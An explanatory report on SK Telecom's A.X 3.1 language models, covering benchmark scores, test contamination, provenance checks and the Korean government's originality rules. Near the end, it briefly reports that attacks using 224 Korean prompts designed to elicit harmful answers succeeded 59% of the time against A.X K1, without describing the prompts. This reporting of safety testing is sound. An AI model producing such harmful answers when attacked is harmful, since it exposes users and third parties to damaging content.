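SK Telecom tested Qwen3-8B with its reasoning mode off. This is fair in one respect, because Light has no such mode and reasoning makes answers slower and more expensive. But users of Qwen3-8B can turn it on. For the larger Qwen3-14B, Hong and colleagues found that reasoning added 8 points on KMMLU-Redux and 7 on KMMLU-Pro. A similar gain would put Qwen3-8B far ahead of Light on both benchmarks.

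The errors in KMMLU affect its rankings less than their number suggests. Hong and colleagues found that KMMLU and KMMLU-Redux rank models almost identically, with a correlation of 0.995 (1 would mean the same order). A.X 3.1 scores higher on both benchmarks than the rivals SK Telecom chose for comparison.

A more serious concern is that the test questions may have been in the models' training data. KMMLU's questions came from websites that collect old exam papers, and a developer gathering a lot of Korean web text may include those pages. Hong and colleagues found traces of 1.88% of KMMLU in the Korean part of FineWeb2, a large public collection of web text, but none of KMMLU-Pro, which they built from recent government exam papers. SK Telecom doesn't state in the A.X 3.1 model cards whether it removed test questions from its training data.

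A.X 3.1 leads Qwen2.5-32B by 7.8 points on KMMLU and 10.5 on KMMLU-Redux, but by only 2.6 on KMMLU-Pro. Light's lead over Qwen2.5-7B also falls, from 12.1 points on KMMLU to 6.7 on KMMLU-Pro. This could be because the training data included KMMLU questions, or because A.X 3.1 is weaker in law and medicine, which KMMLU-Pro tests. The results for A.X 4.0 favour the second explanation, provided SK Telecom trained both models on similar Korean text. A.X 4.0's lead over Qwen2.5-72B grows from 11.9 points on KMMLU to 16.2 on KMMLU-Pro, which would be surprising if that text contained many KMMLU questions.

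### Tests by outsiders

No substantial independent evaluation covers A.X 3.1 or A.X 3.1 Light. *KoSimpleQA* (2025), a test of factual accuracy in Korean, includes open models with fewer than 70 billion parameters from several Korean developers, but not A.X 3.1. *KCSAT-ML* (2026), which uses mathematics questions from the Korean college entrance exam, includes a different SK Telecom model instead, A.X 4.0 Light, and *KLEAR* (2026) includes another, A.X K1. One developer who fine-tuned A.X 3.1 Light also tested the original, but only on their own set of questions and without comparing it with rival models.

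The weights and all four Korean tests are public, so anyone with suitable hardware could check SK Telecom's figures. The agreement on Gemma's scores is some reason to trust the company's measurements, but it isn't a direct check of the A.X 3.1 scores.

### How the scores compare with later models

SK Telecom has since used some of the same tests on its much larger models, in the *A.X K1 Technical Report* and the *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026).

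| Model | Reasoning mode | KMMLU | KMMLU-Pro | CLIcK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A.X 3.1 | none | 69.73 | 54.89 | 77.09 |
| A.X 4.0 | none | 78.32 | 72.43 | 83.51 |
| A.X K1 | off | 73.0 | 60.3 | 77.2 |
| A.X K1 | on | 80.2 | 68.1 | 84.9 |
| A.X K2 | on | not given | 80.5 | 91.6 |

Most of A.X K1's improvement over A.X 3.1 in Korean appears only when reasoning is on. With reasoning off, A.X K1 is only 3 points ahead on KMMLU and level on CLIcK. The CLIcK comparison is slightly unfair to A.X K1, which SK Telecom tested without the step-by-step prompt it had used for A.X 3.1. A.X K1 has 15 times as many parameters as A.X 3.1, but it uses only 33 billion of them for each token, about as many as A.X 3.1 uses.

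A.X 4.0, which is built on Qwen, scored higher than A.X K1 on KMMLU-Pro even when A.X K1 used reasoning. A.X K2 is the first in-house model to beat A.X 4.0 on that benchmark, by 8 points. The only KMMLU score SK Telecom gives for A.X K2 is 78.41, for the base model before instruction tuning.

By 2026, A.X 3.1 was far behind on professional knowledge. Every model in the A.X K2 comparison, including those from Chinese and American developers, scores at least 66 on KMMLU-Pro. A.X 3.1 compares better on CLIcK. Its score of 77.09 is still slightly above the 76.1 that SK Telecom measured for MiniMax-M2.7, a Chinese reasoning model with 230 billion parameters, though the company tested the two models differently.

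In August 2026, *Motif 47 points, Upstage 37 points, SK 35 points* (Kim, 2026) reported that SK Telecom's newer model, its entry in the government competition, scored 35 on an index run by the testing company Artificial Analysis. The index has no separate test of Korean (Money Today, 2026), so the score doesn't show how good the model is in Korean.

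## Do the models show that SK Telecom can pretrain independently?

Strictly, a model is trained from scratch if its training began from random weights. The phrase can also suggest that the developer created the model's design or used no foreign models or data, but the strict sense requires neither. A developer can copy Meta's published design down to the number of layers, start from random weights and train on American web text, and the result still counts as trained from scratch.

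A model can meet SK Telecom's looser definition, that the company did every stage of the work itself, and still start from another company's weights. SK Telecom did all of its training for A.X 4.0 in-house, for example, but started from Alibaba's weights.

### The shape of A.X 3.1

The design of A.X 3.1 draws heavily on Meta's work, although SK Telecom's claim of independence covers the design too. Both models run on the standard software for Llama models, and their dimensions almost match those of two models that Meta published in 2023.

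| Model | Layers | Hidden size | Feed-forward size | Query heads | Key-value heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A.X 3.1 | 48 | 8,192 | 21,824 | 64 | 8 |
| Code Llama 34B | 48 | 8,192 | 22,016 | 64 | 8 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 64 | 5,120 | 27,648 | 40 | 8 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 80 | 8,192 | 29,568 | 64 | 8 |
| A.X 3.1 Light | 32 | 4,096 | 10,880 | 32 | 32 |
| Llama 2 7B | 32 | 4,096 | 11,008 | 32 | 32 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 28 | 3,584 | 18,944 | 28 | 4 |

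SK Telecom probably took Meta's formula for feed-forward size and applied its own rounding before training started, which would explain the small differences between their models' sizes. Meta's formula multiplies the hidden size by 8/3, which gives 21,845.3 for the larger model and 10,922.7 for the smaller, and then rounds up to a multiple of 256 to get 22,016 and 11,008. Rounding the same two numbers down to a multiple of 64 gives SK Telecom's 21,824 and 10,880.

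The feed-forward sizes are mild evidence that SK Telecom didn't copy Meta's weights. Meta's feed-forward matrices would have to be trimmed to fit A.X 3.1, and a developer who trimmed them would have no obvious reason to choose exactly these sizes for both models. The vocabularies also differ, with 102,400 tokens in A.X 3.1 and about 32,000 in Meta's two models.

The dimensions also rule out continual pre-training from a Qwen2.5 model, the method SK Telecom used for A.X 4.0, because it keeps a model's shape and neither A.X 3.1 model has the shape of a Qwen2.5 model. A developer could still reach A.X 3.1's shape by removing layers from Qwen2.5-72B and narrowing the rest, since the two models have the same hidden size and number of heads. The benchmark scores make this less likely. A.X 4.0 kept Qwen's strong English knowledge, while A.X 3.1 is 8 points behind Qwen2.5-32B on MMLU, as one would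 expect of a model trained mainly on Korean with far fewer tokens. But a model also loses knowledge when it is cut down, so the scores can't rule out that A.X 3.1 was made this way.

### How outsiders could check the weights

Because SK Telecom published the weights, anyone can compare them with another model's. A common measure is cosine similarity, which treats two matrices as long lists of numbers and gives 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are unrelated. Two unrelated random 8,192 by 8,192 attention matrices would typically score within about 0.0001 of zero. Continual pre-training changes weights gradually, so a derived model usually scores far higher against its parent. The attention matrices of A.X 3.1, Code Llama 34B and Qwen2.5-72B have the same sizes, so they are simple to compare.

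A developer could disguise a copy by shuffling the order of its neurons, which lowers the similarity without changing the model's output. Shuffling doesn't change a matrix's singular values, so comparing those would still reveal the copy. It is unclear whether anyone has run either test on A.X 3.1.

Training records would be more direct evidence. A model's loss is the average of −ln(*p*), where *p* is the probability it gave the correct token. A model with random weights gives each of the 102,400 tokens in its vocabulary about the same probability, so its loss starts near ln(102,400), or about 11.5. If the model starts from trained weights, the loss starts much lower, or falls very quickly if the tokenizer is new. A log of the first few thousand steps or snapshots saved during training would show the difference.

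SK Telecom has published neither for A.X 3.1. It also hasn't released a technical report or the base models, the versions from after pretraining but before instruction tuning. Researchers could use the base models to measure what pretraining alone had achieved.

The A.X 3.1 cards also contain no safety evaluation, which matters for deploying the models but not for determining where the weights came from. SK Telecom later tested A.X K1, a much larger model than A.X 3.1, on 224 Korean prompts designed to elicit harmful answers, and reported the results alongside those for A.X K2. With reasoning off, the attacks on A.X K1 succeeded 59% of the time, though the rate for A.X 3.1 could be higher or lower.

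### The government's originality rule

The ministry chose five of the 15 consortia that applied to the Sovereign AI Foundation Model project. Financial News' *SK Telecom Elite Team Unveils Korea's First 500B-Scale AI Model 'A.X K1'* (2025) lists their leaders as SK Telecom, LG AI Research, Naver Cloud, NC AI and Upstage. After the selection, the ministry judged SK Telecom on the new models it built for the project, not on A.X 3.1.

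The ministry's minimum condition for originality was close to the strict meaning of "from scratch". A team could use published designs and open-source code, but it had to initialise and train the weights itself. In January 2026, Naver Cloud failed to meet this condition because its entry contained an image encoder with weights from Alibaba's Qwen. NC AI was eliminated because of its overall score. Motif Technologies later joined the three remaining teams for the second phase.

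Upstage had faced a more serious accusation earlier that month. The head of Sionic AI, another Korean startup, alleged that Upstage had derived its model from the Chinese model GLM-4.5-Air, citing high cosine similarity between the two models' normalisation weights. This similarity is poor evidence because normalisation weights commonly start at 1 and stay positive, so they look alike even in unrelated models. Upstage presented its training logs and intermediate checkpoints in public, and its accuser apologised. SK Telecom could answer a similar accusation about A.X 3.1 in the same way if it kept those records.

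Critics also noted that the code SK Telecom had published for running A.X K1 resembled that of the Chinese company DeepSeek. SK Telecom said it had trained the model from scratch. The code is similar because A.X K1 uses parts of DeepSeek's design and needs similar code to run, so the similarity is not evidence of whether the model started from random weights or existing ones.

SK Telecom announced on 16 January that it had passed the first phase (Star News Korea, 2026). A.X K1 scored 9.2 out of 10 on the National Information Society Agency (NIA) benchmark, tying with LG for first place, according to SK Telecom's *SKT Consortium Advances to Phase 2 of Sovereign AI Foundation Model Project*.

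For the second phase, the ministry responded to calls for stricter originality checks and more attention to practical use by raising the related points from 10 to 15. Ten outside experts checked the minimum originality standard while they scored the teams' technology and plans, as 서 reported in *독파모 2차 세부 평가 공개…SKT·LG 각각 2개 분야 1위* (2026). SK Telecom came first overall. 최, 안 and 서 (2026), in *과기정통부, 독파모 세부점수 공개…SKT 1위·업스테이지 순*, give the full scores:

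| Team | Benchmarks (of 40) | Experts (of 35) | Users (of 25) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SK Telecom | 22.2 | 29.3 | 19.1 | 70.6 |
| Upstage | 22.7 | 29.1 | 18.1 | 69.9 |
| LG AI Research | 20.6 | 29.5 | 18.9 | 69.0 |
| Motif Technologies | 24.6 | 27.1 | 14.1 | 65.8 |

The ranking is weak evidence about pretraining. SK Telecom led Upstage by less than a point, and its best results came from users and from the NIA benchmark, where it scored 13.4 out of 15. It scored 8.8 out of 25 on the international benchmark index, below the four-team average of 9.48. The originality check is more relevant because outside experts reviewed SK Telecom's entry and did not reject it, but they were judging A.X K2, a year after A.X 3.1.

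The ministry eliminated Motif and promised the other three teams more Nvidia B200 GPUs, according to 안's *독파모 3강에 LG AI연구원·SKT·업스테이지⋯"격차 미세⋯고성능 GPU 확대 계획* (2026). It planned to choose two final teams at the end of 2026, according to 서's *독파모 2차 나선 SKT 'A.X K2'…성능 향상 비결은 데이터 '옥석 가리기'* (2026).

### A.X K1 and A.X K2 as evidence

SK Telecom has published far more about these two models than about A.X 3.1. Both are mixture-of-experts models. Most of their layers contain many feed-forward networks, called experts, and each token passes through only a few of them. This lets a developer add parameters without increasing the computation per token.

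| | A.X 3.1 | A.X K1 | A.X K2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total parameters | 34 billion | 519 billion | 688 billion |
| Parameters used per token | 34 billion | 33 billion | 33 billion |
| Pretraining tokens | 2.1 trillion | about 9.3 trillion | about 8.2 trillion |
| GPUs | not published | 1,024, later 1,536 (H200) | 512 (B200) |
| Pretraining time | not published | about 73 days | about 70 days |
| Estimated FLOPs | 4.4 × 10²³ | 1.8 × 10²⁴ | 1.6 × 10²⁴ |

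The last row uses the rule of six operations per parameter per token, counting only the parameters each token uses. SK Telecom had budgeted more compute for A.X K1 than the row shows, about 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOPs, assuming that 1,024 GPUs would each sustain 384 trillion operations per second for 75 days.

The published figures are consistent with each other. A.X K1's estimated total computation averages roughly 190 trillion operations per second per GPU, below the highest speed SK Telecom measured, 302 trillion. For A.X K2, the average is about 520 trillion on newer, faster chips. Both speeds are plausible for the hardware, so SK Telecom had enough computing power to train both models from random weights in the time it reports.

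The problems SK Telecom describes are better evidence of skill than the totals. In its first configuration, A.X K1 trained at only 95 trillion operations per second per GPU. The engineers nearly tripled that by changing how they split the model across machines, then gained a little more from lower-precision arithmetic. Training was still slower than planned, so they added 512 GPUs several days into the run. They had also tested design choices on a 20-billion-parameter model, and the *A.X K1 Technical Report* includes its early loss curves. They rejected a more efficient form of attention that had looked promising in small experiments but proved unreliable in larger trial runs.

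A team that only adapted existing models would have had little need to solve these problems. The account comes from SK Telecom itself, but unlike the A.X 3.1 model cards, it is detailed enough for specialists to find inconsistencies.

SK Telecom then trained A.X K2 on fewer tokens and got much better results. It scored documents for educational value and difficulty, and used the scores to select about half of the roughly 16.2 trillion tokens it had collected. The improvement suggests that the company learned from its first attempt, although better synthetic data and longer post-training also contributed.

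It is less clear how much of this was self-funded. Computer Weekly reported that the consortium built A.X K1 without government support, on GPUs it procured itself. But SK Telecom acknowledges ministry grants in its report, including one for data. Both accounts can be right if the state helped pay for data and other costs but not GPUs.

### Borrowed designs

SK Telecom's claim to an original design is weaker. A.X K1 and A.X K2 have 61 layers and a hidden size of 7,168, the same as DeepSeek-V3, and A.X K2 also has the same number of experts per layer, 256. SK Telecom adopted a form of attention from DeepSeek that compresses the key-value cache. It based A.X K1's normalisation on Google's Gemma and chose 64 attention heads after studying results from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI. In July 2025, the company spoke of researching architectures beyond the transformer, but A.X K1 and A.X K2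 are both transformers.

The company makes its strongest design claim about A.X K2's Sparse Gated Attention, which reads only 2,048 selected positions for each token instead of the whole text. Kim Tae-yoon, who leads SK Telecom's model development, called it independently developed in an interview reported in *SKT 독파모 개발 총괄 "A.X K2, 일하는 AI로 무게중심 옮겨* (안, 2026). According to SK Telecom's technical report, however, the company adopted the method of selecting positions from DeepSeek, and the gating, which adjusts each attention head's output, from a paper by researchers at Alibaba. Its own contribution was to combine the two and find a way to train the selector with less compute.

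That is useful engineering, and developers commonly borrow published ideas. DeepSeek and Alibaba also build on the transformer, which Google researchers invented. Hardly any developer would count as independent if that required an entirely original design.

### Text from Qwen-based models

SK Telecom's use of other models' output limits its independence more than the borrowed designs do. The Qwen-based A.X 4.0 models wrote some of A.X K1's training text, and an image-reading model from the same family extracted more from PDFs. The rewritten web pages and the PDF text together supplied trillions of the roughly 10 trillion training tokens. SK Telecom calls A.X 4.0 an in-house model in the report and doesn't mention that it is based on Qwen.

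A model can start from random weights and still be influenced by Qwen through its training text. A comparison of weights would show no trace of Qwen if the model had only been trained on Qwen's output. Suppose a share *s* of the training text comes from a teacher model with distribution *T*, meaning the probabilities it gives to different texts, and the rest comes from human sources with distribution *H*. Training lowers the average value of −ln(*p*), where *p* is the probability the new model gives to a text. This average is lowest when the new model's distribution is *sT* + (1 − *s*)*H*, so training moves the model towards the teacher in proportion to *s*, whatever its initial weights.

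How much of a model's knowledge enters the training data depends on the task it is given. Text extracted from a PDF contains mostly what the document's author wrote. A rewritten web page keeps the page's facts but takes on the model's phrasing and some of its errors. SK Telecom also had models write explanations of technical topics from keywords, and the facts in those explanations come from the models. The company says it did this to draw out knowledge stored in the "teacher models".

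SK Telecom has not published a comparison of A.X K1 with a version trained without the synthetic text, so nobody outside the company can tell how much that text helped. Training two small models, one with the synthetic text and one without, would give a rough estimate.

A.X K2 still depended on outside models and data. SK Telecom generated new synthetic text with A.X 4.0 and stronger open models. The English web text came mainly from a collection assembled by Nvidia. In the first training stage, A.X K2 was trained on 3.68 trillion tokens of English web text and 1.12 trillion from SK Telecom's own Korean crawl. For the later reinforcement learning, in which the model is trained using scores given to its answers, an unnamed external model supplied reference answers.

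### The link back to A.X 3.1

SK Telecom doesn't cite A.X 3.1 in either report. In the A.X K1 report, "previous model" means A.X 4.0, which is based on Qwen. The documents therefore don't show that any of A.X 3.1's data, code or training methods went into the later models.

The timing suggests a connection between A.X 3.1 and A.X K1. SK Telecom developed A.X K1 in about four months and unveiled it at the end of December 2025, so the work began within weeks of A.X 3.1's release. Kim Tae-yoon led the model division throughout. A.X K1 has 519 billion parameters, and a company whose staff had never pretrained a large model would struggle to pretrain it on that schedule. The staff's experience with the A.X 3 series probably mattered more than any files they reused.

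The later models also make SK Telecom's claim about A.X 3.1 more believable. A team that could train A.X K1 from random weights in the autumn of 2025 could very probably have trained a model that needed a quarter of the computing a few months earlier. This removes the most obvious reason to doubt the claim, a lack of ability, but it doesn't prove that SK Telecom trained A.X 3.1 from scratch.

### SK Telecom's case

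SK Telecom builds its own models for sovereignty and cost, according to Fierce Network's *SK Telecom's AI model push offers a blueprint for telcos seeking sovereignty*. The company argues that Korean industry and government need a capable model that they control. When it released A.X K2, SK Telecom announced that it had made three compressed versions of A.X K1 with the Ministry of National Defense and that the two plan to deploy them across the armed forces. Some outsiders accept the company's argument. Digital Today reported that a vice president at the Korean AI company 42Maru wrote that A.X K1 had value "beyond from-scratch" and reached technological sovereignty on a scale he had proposed.

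Pretraining its own models matters less for a model that is already installed, because the armed forces could also run downloaded Qwen weights on a closed network, and Alibaba could not switch them off. It matters more for the next model, which SK Telecom can build regardless of what Alibaba publishes. The company plans to follow A.X K2 with a model of about a trillion parameters. It could now generate the synthetic text for that model with A.X K2 instead of A.X 4.0. This would make the dependence on Qwen less direct, though A.X K2 was trained partly on text generated by A.X 4.0.
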